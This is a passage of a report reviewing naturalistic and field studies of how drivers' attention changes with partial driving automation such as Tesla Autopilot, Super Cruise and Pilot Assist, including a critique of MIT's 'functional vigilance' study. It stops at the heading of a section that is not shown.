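# How Drivers' Attention Changes with Extended Use of Partial Driving Automation: Naturalistic and Field Studies

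## What partial automation asks of drivers and how their attention is observed

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have fitted cameras and sensors to cars with these systems to record where drivers look, where they keep their hands and what else they do on ordinary trips. Most of the published recordings come from cars running software from 2016 to 2022, and some manufacturers have since changed both the automation and how it monitors drivers.

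Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centering, and some cars add automated lane changes, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. ACC controls speed but not steering. It holds a speed that the driver chooses, slows down to keep a set distance from a slower car ahead, and accelerates again when the way is clear. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

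### Levels of automation and the driver's job

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The duties in the last column below follow the plain-language version that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, publishes for car buyers.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person does |
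|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warnings and momentary interventions at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steering or speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steering and speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The whole driving task, within limits | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The whole driving task, in limited areas | Rides |
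| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The whole driving task, everywhere | Rides |

ACC on its own is Level 1. The level describes whichever feature is running at the time, so a single motorway trip can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 as the driver switches functions on and off. Researchers therefore have to know, second by second, which functions were active. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only momentarily.

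Drivers may stop watching the road only at Level 3 and above. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the approval rules for Level 2 systems administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), explains why. A Level 3 system must manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within its operating limits, whereas a Level 2 system handles common situations and may fail to recognize others. A system cannot warn of a hazard it has not recognized, so the driver has to keep watching, which is why the regulation leaves responsibility for the car with the driver throughout. SAE defines roles by what the design expects of each party, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver but is failing to do what the role requires.

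In a real car, the division of labor between driver and system is less clear. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation* (2017), Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues used the owner's manual of the Tesla Model S for software versions 7 and 8 to chart when each feature works. The speed ranges differed by feature and software version, and the conditions also included road curvature, lane markings and traffic ahead. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Drivers can foresee some of its limits, such as a tollbooth or a tunnel, but others, such as fading lane lines, appear within seconds. The driver therefore has to watch the road and also judge whether the feature should be on at all. Of 13 Tesla owners who answered a questionnaire in late 2016, seven said that they often used Autopilot in rain or snow, which the manual lists as harming its performance, and only six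 had learned about the system from the manual. The respondents were volunteers from around Boston, and twelve were men, so their answers are weak evidence about Tesla owners in general.

### Torque, cameras and hands

The older way to check on a driver is to measure torque, the turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. Tesla's cars use torque because they cannot detect hands directly, according to Electrek (2024), a news site for electric vehicles. This method misses hands that rest on the wheel without turning it. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that in a month-long study of 14 people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then relied on torque alone, about half of the attention reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The opposite error, counting a driver who nudges the wheel while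 reading a phone as attentive, matters more for safety.

The other way to observe attention is with a camera that faces the driver and software that estimates where the head and eyes point. The quality of these systems varies. For ratings published in March 2024, IIHS engineers tested 14 systems by blocking the camera lens, hiding the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel. Two Ford systems issued alerts at once when the lens or face was covered. A BMW system did not react, and the Mercedes-Benz had no such camera, though both cars detected hands off the wheel. None of the 14 met every monitoring requirement. IIHS rated the overall safeguards of one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, and still listed those ratings in January 2026. The Tesla software tested predated a December 2023 recall.

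Whether a system requires hands on the wheel is a separate matter from which sensor monitors the driver. Volvo's Pilot Assist required hands on the wheel in every version that IIHS studied. Super Cruise does not; it tracks where the driver is looking and issues an alert when the gaze strays for too long, according to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*. Hands-on systems can also use cameras. According to its May 2024 release notes, Tesla made the cabin camera the main check on driver attention in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable Level 2 package. In April 2025, the owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Studies of Autopilot from the years when it relied only on steering-wheel torque therefore describe drivers who were monitored differently.

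European rules are moving toward allowing hands-free driving on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted draft amendments that would permit it if the system monitors the driver's gaze, and sent them on for a vote in June 2026. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that drivers can look at the road without paying attention to it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative also had reservations because the change might bring such systems too close to automated driving.

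ETSC's objection has support in vision research, and it applies to researchers' cameras as well as carmakers'. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees at the center of gaze, people can shift attention without moving their eyes, and they can miss an object they are looking straight at. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, link such lapses to crashes at T-intersections, where drivers look toward an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it. Eyes-on-road time is therefore an upper limit on how long a driver was supervising, while a glance away is a fairly good sign of a gap in supervision. The review reports that experienced drivers can hold a lane with peripheral vision alone but respond slowly when the car ahead brakes suddenly. Lane centering already handles the lane keeping, so the driver's remaining task is mostly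 to notice what the system has missed.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

The concern that people lose attention during long periods of monitoring predates Level 2 cars. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British radar operators to watch a rigged clock for two hours and spot errors in the sweep of its hand. Their accuracy fell steeply after 30 minutes, and more recent versions of the experiment have found a drop after 15 (*What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, Scientific American, July 2016). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

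NASA researchers who studied highly automated cockpits found that the more dependable the automation was, the harder pilots found it to monitor. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told a magazine that watching a system that performs well is very tiring. He added that a pilot at cruising altitude usually has minutes to regain control, while a driver has about one second. Complacency is a related idea: people supervise a system less closely after experience with it because it usually works. In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE regulators warn that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it over time. They cite no driving data for this premise there.

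A vigilance decrement sets in within one drive and should fade with rest, whereas complacency builds up from drive to drive and should still be there the next morning. Drivers may also look away simply because they want to. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, argued in the same article that nobody will buy a partly automated car just to monitor it, and that people who already eat and use their phones at the wheel will buy one to do more of the same. If he is right, inattention should show up in the first days of ownership and need not grow. Results from Mackworth's clock test may also not apply to motorway driving, because his operators had one dull display, whereas a driver has a changing scene and can switch the automation off before a difficult stretch.

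### How an instrumented car yields data

Telling these accounts apart requires a naturalistic driving study, which records people's everyday driving over a long period. Several of the best-known results on partial automation come from one such project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017). By 2017, the project had recorded 122 drivers in 29 vehicles, 23 of them Teslas, over 511,638 miles, producing 7.1 billion frames of video. A consortium that includes carmakers, suppliers and insurers supports the work.

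Three cameras in each car film the driver's face, the driver's body and hands, and the road ahead, and in some cars a fourth films the instrument cluster. A recorder in the trunk stores the video together with GPS position, motion sensor readings and the messages on the car's internal network, which include speed and, where the researchers can decode them, the state of the automation. Software aligns these data at 30 frames per second, so an analyst can look up what the car was doing when any frame of the driver's face was recorded. The team deletes trips by drivers who have not consented, trips that volunteers ask to withdraw, and trips shorter than 30 seconds.

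Some volunteers have the equipment installed in their own cars for more than a year. Others borrow an MIT car, such as a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist or a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, and commute in it for about four weeks. Borrowers first get about an hour and a half of training and at least 30 minutes of highway driving with a researcher who can answer questions, which is more instruction than many buyers receive. Researchers can use the loans to study how people learn a new system, and the owned cars to study settled habits. However, an owner may have used Autopilot for some time before the first recording, and the software can change during the study. Tesla, for example, introduced its hands-on requirement with version 8.

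Researchers then have to convert the video into numerical data. Fridman and colleagues wanted computer vision to do most of this work, because the face camera alone had produced 2.2 billion frames, or roughly 20,000 hours. Much of the research still relies on human annotators, who review selected clips and mark where the driver looks, whether the hands are on the wheel, and whether the driver is eating or holding a phone.

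### Epochs, glances and odds

An epoch is a short clip of driving selected for coding, such as the ten seconds before and after an alert. Epochs chosen around alerts or the moment when the automation switches off show drivers at unusual times, so researchers may learn little from them about attention during the uneventful driving in between.

An off-road glance is a look at anything other than the road ahead, the mirrors and the windows, and a long glance is one that lasts more than two seconds, though definitions differ between studies. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 58 meters in two seconds. Total off-road glance time doesn't show how long each glance lasted. Ten one-second glances and two five-second glances both total ten seconds, but each five-second glance leaves a much longer stretch of road unwatched.

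In this report, disengagement means the automation switching off, whether the driver or the system ends it. Inattention means the driver looking away, doing another task or otherwise not supervising, which the UN regulation and some papers call "driver disengagement".

Studies often compare conditions using an odds ratio, which is the odds of a behavior in one condition divided by its odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, annotators might code 200 epochs with the automation on and 200 with it off, then divide the odds of the behavior in the first set by its odds in the second.

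- Phone in hand in 40 epochs with automation and 20 without: odds of 40 to 160 and 20 to 180.
- Odds ratio: (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 2.25.

In this example, phone use doubled from 10% to 20% of epochs, but the odds ratio is 2.25. The difference is larger for more common behaviors, so a doubling from 30% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 3.5. An odds ratio for phone use also doesn't directly measure crash risk. Because epochs from the same driver resemble each other, 200 epochs from ten drivers provide less information than 200 epochs from 200 drivers.

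### A month against an hour

In a typical on-road experiment, a researcher rides along, chooses the road and tells the driver what to do and when. Such an experiment can last long enough for a vigilance decrement to appear, but it cannot show whether supervision declines over weeks of use as drivers become complacent. It may also miss phone use, since few people will pick up a phone with a researcher in the next seat.

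Drivers' attention on their first day with partial automation may differ greatly from their attention weeks later. In a study of 29 volunteers who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks, IIHS and MIT researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. Two groups did more non-driving activities while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was about as distracted in both halves. A first-day test would have missed the rise in the first two groups, and whether it would have detected the third group's distraction depends on how early in the first two weeks the habit began. Finding that out requires recordings of the same drivers from their first trips onward, with manual driving on similar roads for comparison.

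## Everyday driving with and without automation compared

The simplest way to test whether partial automation draws drivers' attention away from the road is to film the same people on ordinary trips with the system on and off. Russell, Blanco and colleagues found no clear effect in NHTSA's first such study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018). They concluded that drivers were actively supervising the automation and did no more non-driving tasks with it than without it. Other studies, of car owners, Tesla commuters and Mercedes test cars, have found that drivers look away more with automation on, or at least for longer at a time.

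### Borrowed cars around Washington

For the NHTSA study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute lent ten cars to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each between September 2016 and December 2017. The cars were two each of the 2017 Audi Q7, 2015 Infiniti Q50, 2016 Mercedes-Benz E350, 2015 Tesla Model S (software version 8.0) and 2016 Volvo XC90. Some steered continuously, while others steered only as the car neared a lane marking. All required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and their alerts depended on steering input or lane position.

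The borrowers were 25 to 54 years old and drove at least 60 miles each weekday. Most had little or no experience with automation, and all had passed a driving record check. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both ACC and automatic steering on, which is 43% of the miles driven at 40 mph or more.

For each driver, the team randomly selected up to twelve 15-second epochs with both functions on, up to twelve with one on, and up to twelve with neither on. All came from driving above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings. Annotators recorded where the driver looked and what else the driver was doing, counting glances at mirrors as on-road and glances at the instrument panel as off-road. Because the borrowers used automation more on interstates and less in rain, the statistical model adjusted for surroundings, weather and traffic, as well as the car and the driver's age and sex.

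Drivers were doing something besides driving in about 60% of the 1,295 epochs with both functions on, 62% of the 1,083 with one on and 66% of the 1,052 with neither. If anything, drivers did slightly less of this with automation, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506). Phone browsing and texting were about as common in all three conditions. In epochs that included a task, drivers had their eyes off the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither, or roughly 2.0 and 1.8 seconds out of 15. This difference was not significant either. Annotators saw both hands off the wheel in 45 of the 1,295 epochs with both functions on. The team also found no relationship between automation and the rate of crashes and near-crashes.

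In a companion study, 48 other drivers each took a Tesla Model S on a four-hour round trip from Blacksburg, Virginia, to Bristol, Tennessee, on a route the researchers chose. They used the automation for 9,143 of about 10,400 miles. Drivers did other tasks in 65% of epochs with both functions on and 73% with neither. During these tasks, their eyes were off the road 21% of the time with automation and 16% without. Neither difference was significant, but only 66 epochs were fully manual, so the study could easily have missed real differences of that size.

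Russell and colleagues cite a 2018 on-road study by Banks and colleagues for the common worry in the literature that partial automation leaves the driver with a long monitoring task. They argue that their own drivers, by contrast, never gave up control and so had nothing to take back. Some of their evidence is ambiguous, though. They interpret frequent use of the instrument panel as a sign of supervision, since the display behind the wheel shows whether the automation is on. But annotators often could not tell what a driver was doing on the center console screen, and this unspecified use went into the same category, so changing a radio station could count as monitoring the car.

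### Owners in their own cars

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), also from Virginia Tech, studied people who already owned cars with these functions. They wrote their report, *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity linked to motoring clubs. The institute filmed 30 owners, 22 of them men, for about a year each between November 2016 and June 2018. Twelve drove Teslas and the rest drove Acuras, Fords, Hondas, Hyundais and other makes from model years 2014 to 2017. In a questionnaire at the start, the owners said that they knew and trusted their systems.

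The team paired each ten-second epoch with ACC and lane keeping on with one from the same driver when both were available but off. The two epochs also matched on weekday or weekend, time of day, and speed to within 5 mph. The team used at most one epoch per trip so that a single tired or distracted journey could not dominate the sample. This produced 200 pairs, or about seven per driver.

With automation on, the owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing a task that needed their eyes, their hands or both, compared with manual driving. If they did such tasks in 30% of periods of manual driving, that would mean about 44% with automation. They also looked at things unrelated to driving more often and for longer at a time. While doing a secondary task with automation on, they looked away from the road ahead almost 30% of the time.

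The matching did not account for road type or traffic. Two epochs at 55 mph at the same time of day could come from an empty interstate and a busy arterial road, and a driver might put the phone down on the arterial because of the road. Several of the cars had lane keeping that only nudged them back from the lane line, which Dunn and colleagues acknowledge is not Level 2 automation. Drivers of those cars still had to steer, so including them may have made the effect of true lane centering look smaller.

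The same report includes a second data set of 120 people who borrowed cars for four weeks. These borrowers were more likely to do other tasks and to look away when driving manually, the opposite of what Dunn and colleagues found for owners. The data appear to come from the same recordings as the NHTSA study, since the car models, dates and number of crashes and near-crashes all match, so the two analyses of the borrowers count as one piece of evidence.

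The two groups also differed in driving errors and drowsiness. Owners made fewer errors of judgment, mostly speeding, with automation on (11% of epochs against 17.5% with it off), while borrowers sped slightly more with it on (19% against 16%). Borrowers also showed more signs of drowsiness with both functions on, in 5.4% of the epochs that annotators checked. A sign of drowsiness meant that the driver's eyes were closed for more than 12% of a one-minute stretch. Among owners, only four trips showed signs of drowsiness. The borrowers' drowsiness matters for the NHTSA study's conclusion about active supervision, because a count of tasks and glances would miss a driver who was nodding off with hands on the wheel and no other task.

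### Longer glances hidden in the averages

*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) reports a University of Iowa study, funded by a Toyota research center, in which ten drivers each commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate. The researchers asked them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with, and annotators coded video of the drivers' faces by hand. Drivers spent 74% of glance time looking at the road ahead and 13% looking at the instrument panel.

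With Autopilot on, drivers took longer single glances away from the road. They also spent more time with their eyes off the road within clusters of glances, in which they looked away several times in quick succession. Gaspar and Carney interpret this as a greater willingness to take occasional very long "outlier" glances. Totals and averages tend to hide such glances. The study followed ten drivers who had agreed to use Autopilot as much as possible, so its results cannot be used to estimate how common these glances are among Tesla drivers.

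A 2021 analysis by Noble and colleagues similarly found more frequent and longer glances away from the road with ACC and lane centering on, and a higher chance of glances over two seconds, according to *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022). The analysis found no significant change in the average length of an off-road glance or in whether drivers took up a secondary task. These results are compatible if most glances stay the same and a small number get much longer. Even the NHTSA study shows a trace of this pattern. In epochs without any secondary task, annotators counted eight glances of more than two seconds at the instrument cluster with both functions on, one with a single function on and one with neither.

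### Touchscreen logs from Mercedes test cars

Ebel and colleagues collected data over the air, without video recordings, from more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet between October 2021 and January 2022, so their study covers newer automation than those above. Employees use these cars for testing, transfers and leisure trips. Each car logged every touch on its center screen, its speed and steering angle, and whether ACC and lane centering were on. The car's standard camera behind the steering wheel tracked which area the driver was looking at.

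The researchers grouped touches into sequences, each ending when the driver had not touched the screen for ten seconds. They dropped sequences with a belted passenger, who might have touched the screen, and those in which the automation switched on or off partway through. That left 10,139 of the 30,158 sequences: 8,655 in manual driving, 770 with ACC alone and 714 with ACC and lane centering.

The paper gives two figures for the change in glance length that are hard to reconcile. In the statistical model, the average glance at the screen was 12% longer with ACC and 20% longer with ACC and lane centering than in manual driving. The discussion gives the second difference as 0.45 seconds, but 20% of the model's typical manual glance of about 1.25 seconds is only 0.25 seconds. The 0.45 seconds may be the difference between plain averages, which a few very long glances pull upward, while the model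 uses logarithms, which reduce their influence. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so 20% is the safer figure to quote.

The odds that a touchscreen sequence included a glance of more than two seconds at the screen were 2.7 times as high with ACC as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high with both functions. In the model, the estimated share of sequences with such a glance roughly doubled, from about 28% in manual driving to about 59% with both functions. The table below gives the same estimated share from the fuller model, which includes speed and road curvature.

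| Road and speed | Manual | ACC | ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Straight, 50–100 km/h | 29% | 58% | 65% |
| Straight, over 100 km/h | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Curved, up to 50 km/h | 27% | 48% | 37% |
| Curved, 50–100 km/h | 17% | 27% | 43% |
| Curved, over 100 km/h | 9% | 26% | 65% |

In manual driving, people took fewer long glances as they went faster and fewer still in curves. Drivers using ACC alone were also more careful in faster curves, presumably because they still had to steer. When lane centering was also on, this caution seems to have disappeared in the fastest curves, where the average glance was 47% longer than with ACC alone. The results for the fastest curves are uncertain, however, because some combinations of road, speed and automation had only 30 to 50 sequences. In slow curves, manual and automated driving did not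 differ significantly.

The odds that a touchscreen sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high with both functions on as in manual driving. The odds were 1.6 times as high for lists and did not change for simple buttons. Maps and lists take more looking, so drivers may have been saving these tasks for when the car was steering. The paper concludes that drivers are more likely to start touchscreen tasks during partial automation, but its data do not quite show that. Every sequence begins with a touch, so the analysis cannot show how often drivers start using the screen. The glance models also do not account for how long a sequence lasted, and a longer sequence offers more chances for a long glance.

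Privacy rules prevented the researchers from telling individual drivers apart, so they could not compare the same people with and without automation. Drivers who like the system may be people who look at screens more anyway. All the drivers were employees with a special license for driving prototypes, so they probably knew the cars better than most customers do.

Ebel and colleagues suggest that the fixed limits on screen use in NHTSA's distraction guidelines could instead vary with the level of automation and the demands of the road. They base this on the assumption that drivers kept their driving equally safe in all conditions. That assumption is disputed, and their data contain no measure of safety.

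### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Drivers | Roads | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 120 borrowers, mostly new to automation | Over 40 mph, visible lane markings | All non-driving tasks, including talking; mirrors on-road |
| Dunn and colleagues, owners | 30 owners, familiar with their cars | Over 20 mph | Tasks using eyes or hands; mirrors off-road |
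| Gaspar and Carney | 10 Tesla commuters | Busy interstate | Single glances and clusters of glances |
| Ebel and colleagues | Mercedes employees | Any road, car moving | Glances at the center touchscreen |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different tasks. The most common task in the NHTSA study was talking with a passenger. Tasks that occupied only the mind, such as conversation, fell from 39% of epochs in manual driving to 32% with both functions on, about the same drop as for all tasks together. Tasks that use the eyes or hands therefore probably changed little in that study, and Dunn and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.8 is for those tasks. Ebel and colleagues excluded conversation almost entirely by dropping every sequence with a belted passenger.

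Epoch length also affects these rates, because a longer clip is more likely to include a task. When Russell and colleagues shortened their clips from 15 seconds to 6, the share with a task dropped from 62% to 53%, close to the 52% in an earlier US study of ordinary driving that used six-second clips. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly, although odds ratios within a study are less affected.

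Dunn and colleagues count mirror glances as off-road and Russell and colleagues count them as on-road, so the 30% and 13% of time with eyes off the road cannot be compared. This could also explain why the two analyses of the borrowers differ slightly. If people check their mirrors more when driving manually, counting mirrors as off-road makes manual drivers look less attentive. Ebel and colleagues similarly argue that studies that found no change in average glance length may have missed a real difference by mixing glances that serve driving with glances that do not. Glances at the touchscreen are less ambiguous, although looking at the map may serve driving.

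The NHTSA study could also have missed long glances because they are rare. Its 1,295 automated epochs total about five and a half hours of video, taken from over a thousand hours of automated driving. That is enough to estimate how often drivers talk or hold a phone, but not how often they look away for five seconds. The study's finding of no significant change in eyes-off-road time is therefore compatible with the longer outlier glances that Gaspar and Carney saw.

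The effect of the car model is harder to judge. Teslas made up 12 of the 30 owners' cars but only two of the ten borrowed ones, and Russell and colleagues pooled their results across models. If Autopilot led drivers to look away more than the Audi or Infiniti system did, the pooled figures would understate its effect. The researchers note that all of the borrowed models have since changed. Tesla's later move to camera monitoring is one reason its drivers might behave differently now.

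Dunn and colleagues favor experience as the explanation. They suggest that drivers start in a novelty phase, when they are testing the system and may not trust it, and later come to rely on it too much. The borrowers would then be new users who kept watching, and the owners experienced users who had stopped. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in age range, screening, cars and sampling method, any of which could contribute. The role of trust also fits poorly with the borrowers' answers. At the end of their four weeks, they rated their trust in the automatic steering at 5.9 out of 7 and in the ACC at 5.7. If those are the same drivers, as they appear to be, they trusted the automation and still looked away no more than usual. They may have kept watching because they had not yet formed a habit of looking away, which can take longer to form than trust, or because they were people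 with clean records being cautious in a university's car.

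## The MIT claim that Autopilot drivers stay vigilant, and its critics

Dunn and colleagues suggested that drivers come to rely too much on partial automation as they gain experience with it. If so, people who have driven their own Teslas for a year or more should be among the least watchful. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT came close to the opposite conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They reported that, in the Tesla recordings from their naturalistic driving project, drivers responded in time in every difficult situation the team examined. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicized the finding, while critics questioned how the team chose the drivers and moments of driving it studied.

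### From 18,928 disengagements to zero failures

According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology news site Slashdot, the recordings cover 323,384 miles. Drivers had Autopilot on for 34.8% of that distance, or about 112,400 miles. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second-generation Autopilot hardware, and drivers covered most of the miles with software that was already old by 2019. The results therefore describe an early version of the system.

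Fridman's team analyzed disengagements, usually moments when the driver took over from Autopilot. Annotators examined 18,928 epochs of video around these moments and marked 8,729 of them, about 46%, as containing a "tricky situation", the team's term for a challenging driving scene. Examples in MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) include curves, other cars and a wall too close to the lane. In the other epochs, drivers presumably took over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the highway.

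Several annotators watched the video of each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time to the critical signal, the cue to act.

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Anticipated the situation and kept it from occurring | 90.6% |
| Responded rapidly once it occurred | 4.5% |
| Other | 4.9% |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% |

Rei gives the total as 8,682 tricky situations, but the paper's abstract gives 8,729. The smaller total seems to leave out 47 cases in which, according to MobileSyrup, the car made the correction. MobileSyrup's other two counts, 7,869 cases in which the driver reacted early and 813 that needed a rapid correction, add up to 8,682. The percentages in the table fit the smaller total.

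MobileSyrup also appears to have merged two categories. It reports 813 rapid corrections, or 9.4% of 8,682, which matches the rapid and "other" responses combined. Rei does not explain "other", although that category, with roughly 425 cases, is slightly larger than the rapid one. The annotators classed these cases as neither anticipated nor rapid but still judged them vigilant.

### What the team meant by functional vigilance

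Fridman's team defined functional vigilance as the ability to detect critical signals and to self-regulate, which means choosing when and where to drive manually and when to let the automation drive under supervision. Mackworth's clock test measured only detection, because his radar operators could not choose when their watch began or ended.

The second ability makes the measure more realistic, because a driver can use Autopilot on an easy stretch and switch it off before a hard one. A commenter under Rei's summary, who said he was one of the drivers, wrote that he had learned Autopilot handled the crests of hills badly, which accounted for many of his disengagements. He also watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. A driver like him could do well on functional vigilance without watching the road especially closely the rest of the time.

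Functional vigilance therefore differs from the attention that Russell, Dunn and their colleagues measured. A driver might read messages for several miles, look up before a construction zone and take over in good time. Researchers who count glances would record a lot of inattention, while the MIT annotators would record a timely response. The MIT measure is closer to what matters for safety, since a driver can look at the road without noticing a hazard. However, it depends heavily on hazards being predictable enough for the driver to know when to look up.

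### Two explanations, and what they predict

According to Rei's summary, the team offered two reasons for its result. Drivers learn the system's limits by using it, and tricky situations are common enough to keep them from trusting it too much. In this data set, drivers took over in a tricky situation about once every 13 Autopilot miles, or roughly every 13 minutes at 60 miles per hour.

If Autopilot's flaws kept the drivers alert, as the second explanation holds, drivers may supervise less well as the automation improves. That fits the NASA finding, reported by Scientific American, that pilots found the most dependable automation the hardest to monitor. It also limits how far the MIT result applies to newer cars. A version with a tricky situation every 200 miles might not keep drivers alert, and the MIT data would be little help in predicting that change.

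Automotive journalist Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the most detailed published critique, makes a similar argument in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. He expects functional vigilance to decline as Tesla updates the software and drivers get used to it. He also quotes Musk, who said that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users and blamed complacency rather than a poor understanding of Autopilot.

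Musk's remark counts only weakly against the idea that experience teaches drivers the system's limits. Experienced users drive most of the Autopilot miles, so they could have most of the accidents even if experience made them safer. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare the rate of late responses per mile between new and experienced drivers, which they cannot do with data from a study that found no late responses.

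Fridman's team acknowledged several of these limits. According to Niedermeyer, the paper describes Tesla owners as "tech savvy" and notes that the sample had no high-risk groups such as teenage drivers. The team also warned that safety problems might emerge over longer periods than it had studied. It questioned its annotation of tricky situations and how well functional vigilance reflects actual safety. MobileSyrup, whose coverage was favorable, also reported that the data were not enough to infer the cars' overall safety.

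### Hazards that never led to a takeover

The most serious problem is that the study sampled only disengagements. If a driver failed to notice a hazard and nothing happened, Autopilot stayed on and the annotators had no clip to watch.

Suppose that drivers using Autopilot meet 1,000 hazards that they should respond to. They notice 900 and take over in time. They miss the other 100, and in 99 of those cases Autopilot handles the hazard or another road user gets out of the way. In the last case, the driver looks up late and grabs the wheel. The annotators would see 901 takeovers and rate 900 of them as timely, a success rate of 99.9%, although the drivers had noticed only 90% of the hazards. If the last case had also passed without a takeover, the success rate would have been 100%.

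The death of Joshua Brown illustrates the same problem. In 2016, his Tesla Model S was on Autopilot when it hit a truck turning across the road. If the truck had cleared the road a moment earlier, Brown would probably have driven on with Autopilot still running, and a study that looked only at disengagements would have missed the same failure to respond.

Late takeovers do create epochs, and if drivers had often missed hazards, some of them would have looked up at the last moment and grabbed the wheel. The annotators found no such case among 8,729 tricky situations. If they could recognize a late takeover, this suggests that last-moment rescues were rare among these drivers. It does not rule out longer gaps in supervision that ended harmlessly.

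Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing epochs without regard to what the driver did. Russell and colleagues did this when they drew random clips of automated driving. Researchers could also search the forward video for hazards and check whether the driver had seen each one, including those that Autopilot handled alone.

When they described the recording project, Fridman and colleagues had argued that earlier naturalistic studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes and left most of the driving unanalyzed. But the 2019 result depends on that older method, in which people judge short clips chosen around an event.

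Whether a takeover was timely also does not show where the driver had been looking in the miles before it. MIT researchers later studied Autopilot disengagements again, for example in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). Electrek reported that one analysis of the project's data found drivers were noticeably less attentive with Autopilot on.

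### Judging timeliness from video

The abstract describes the annotation as subjective. Discussing each clip until all the annotators agree can correct individual mistakes, but the final label doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. If two annotators thought a response was late and three thought it was timely, the published label could still be "timely". Independent ratings beforehand would show how much the finding of zero late responses depends on discussion.

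The annotators also knew how each clip ended. According to Niedermeyer, the data set contained no crashes, so every driver in it had acted soon enough to avoid one. Unless the team set a cutoff in advance, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, annotators who could see that a response had worked had little reason to call it late.

Another difficulty is that in the 90.6% of cases in which drivers anticipated the tricky situation, they prevented it from occurring, so nobody can observe what Autopilot would have done. Some takeovers may also have come before a curve by coincidence, because the driver wanted to change lanes or leave at the next exit. Fridman raised a version of this problem in *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview with Musk recorded after the paper came out. When Musk said that Tesla treats every driver input as a sign of error, Fridman replied that a driver may simply be taking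 an exit and asked how Tesla could tell the difference.

The study has no comparison with manual driving, because it judged drivers' responses by how they switched Autopilot off. Its data set includes about 211,000 miles driven without Autopilot, and some drivers must have reacted late to something during those miles. If the annotators had judged similar situations from manual driving and again found no late responses, that would suggest their standard was too lenient to detect ordinary lapses. If they had found some, the absence of late responses with Autopilot would be more impressive.

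A measure that recorded no failures is also poorly suited to detecting gradual change. If a driver looked away for one second at a time in the first month and for four seconds by the twelfth, but still took over in time, the annotators would have rated the driver as vigilant in both months. The result therefore provides little evidence about complacency, which could develop for a long time before it led to a late response.

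The team released the paper on its own website without peer review. Its earlier description of the recording project was peer-reviewed and appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to the page for Fridman and colleagues' study. Niedermeyer writes that Fridman blocked Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker NVIDIA, on Twitter for suggesting that he seek peer review. Reviewers could have asked for the rate of disagreement among annotators and a confidence interval for the reported zero, but they could not have identified hazards that produced no disengagement.

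### Who agreed to take part

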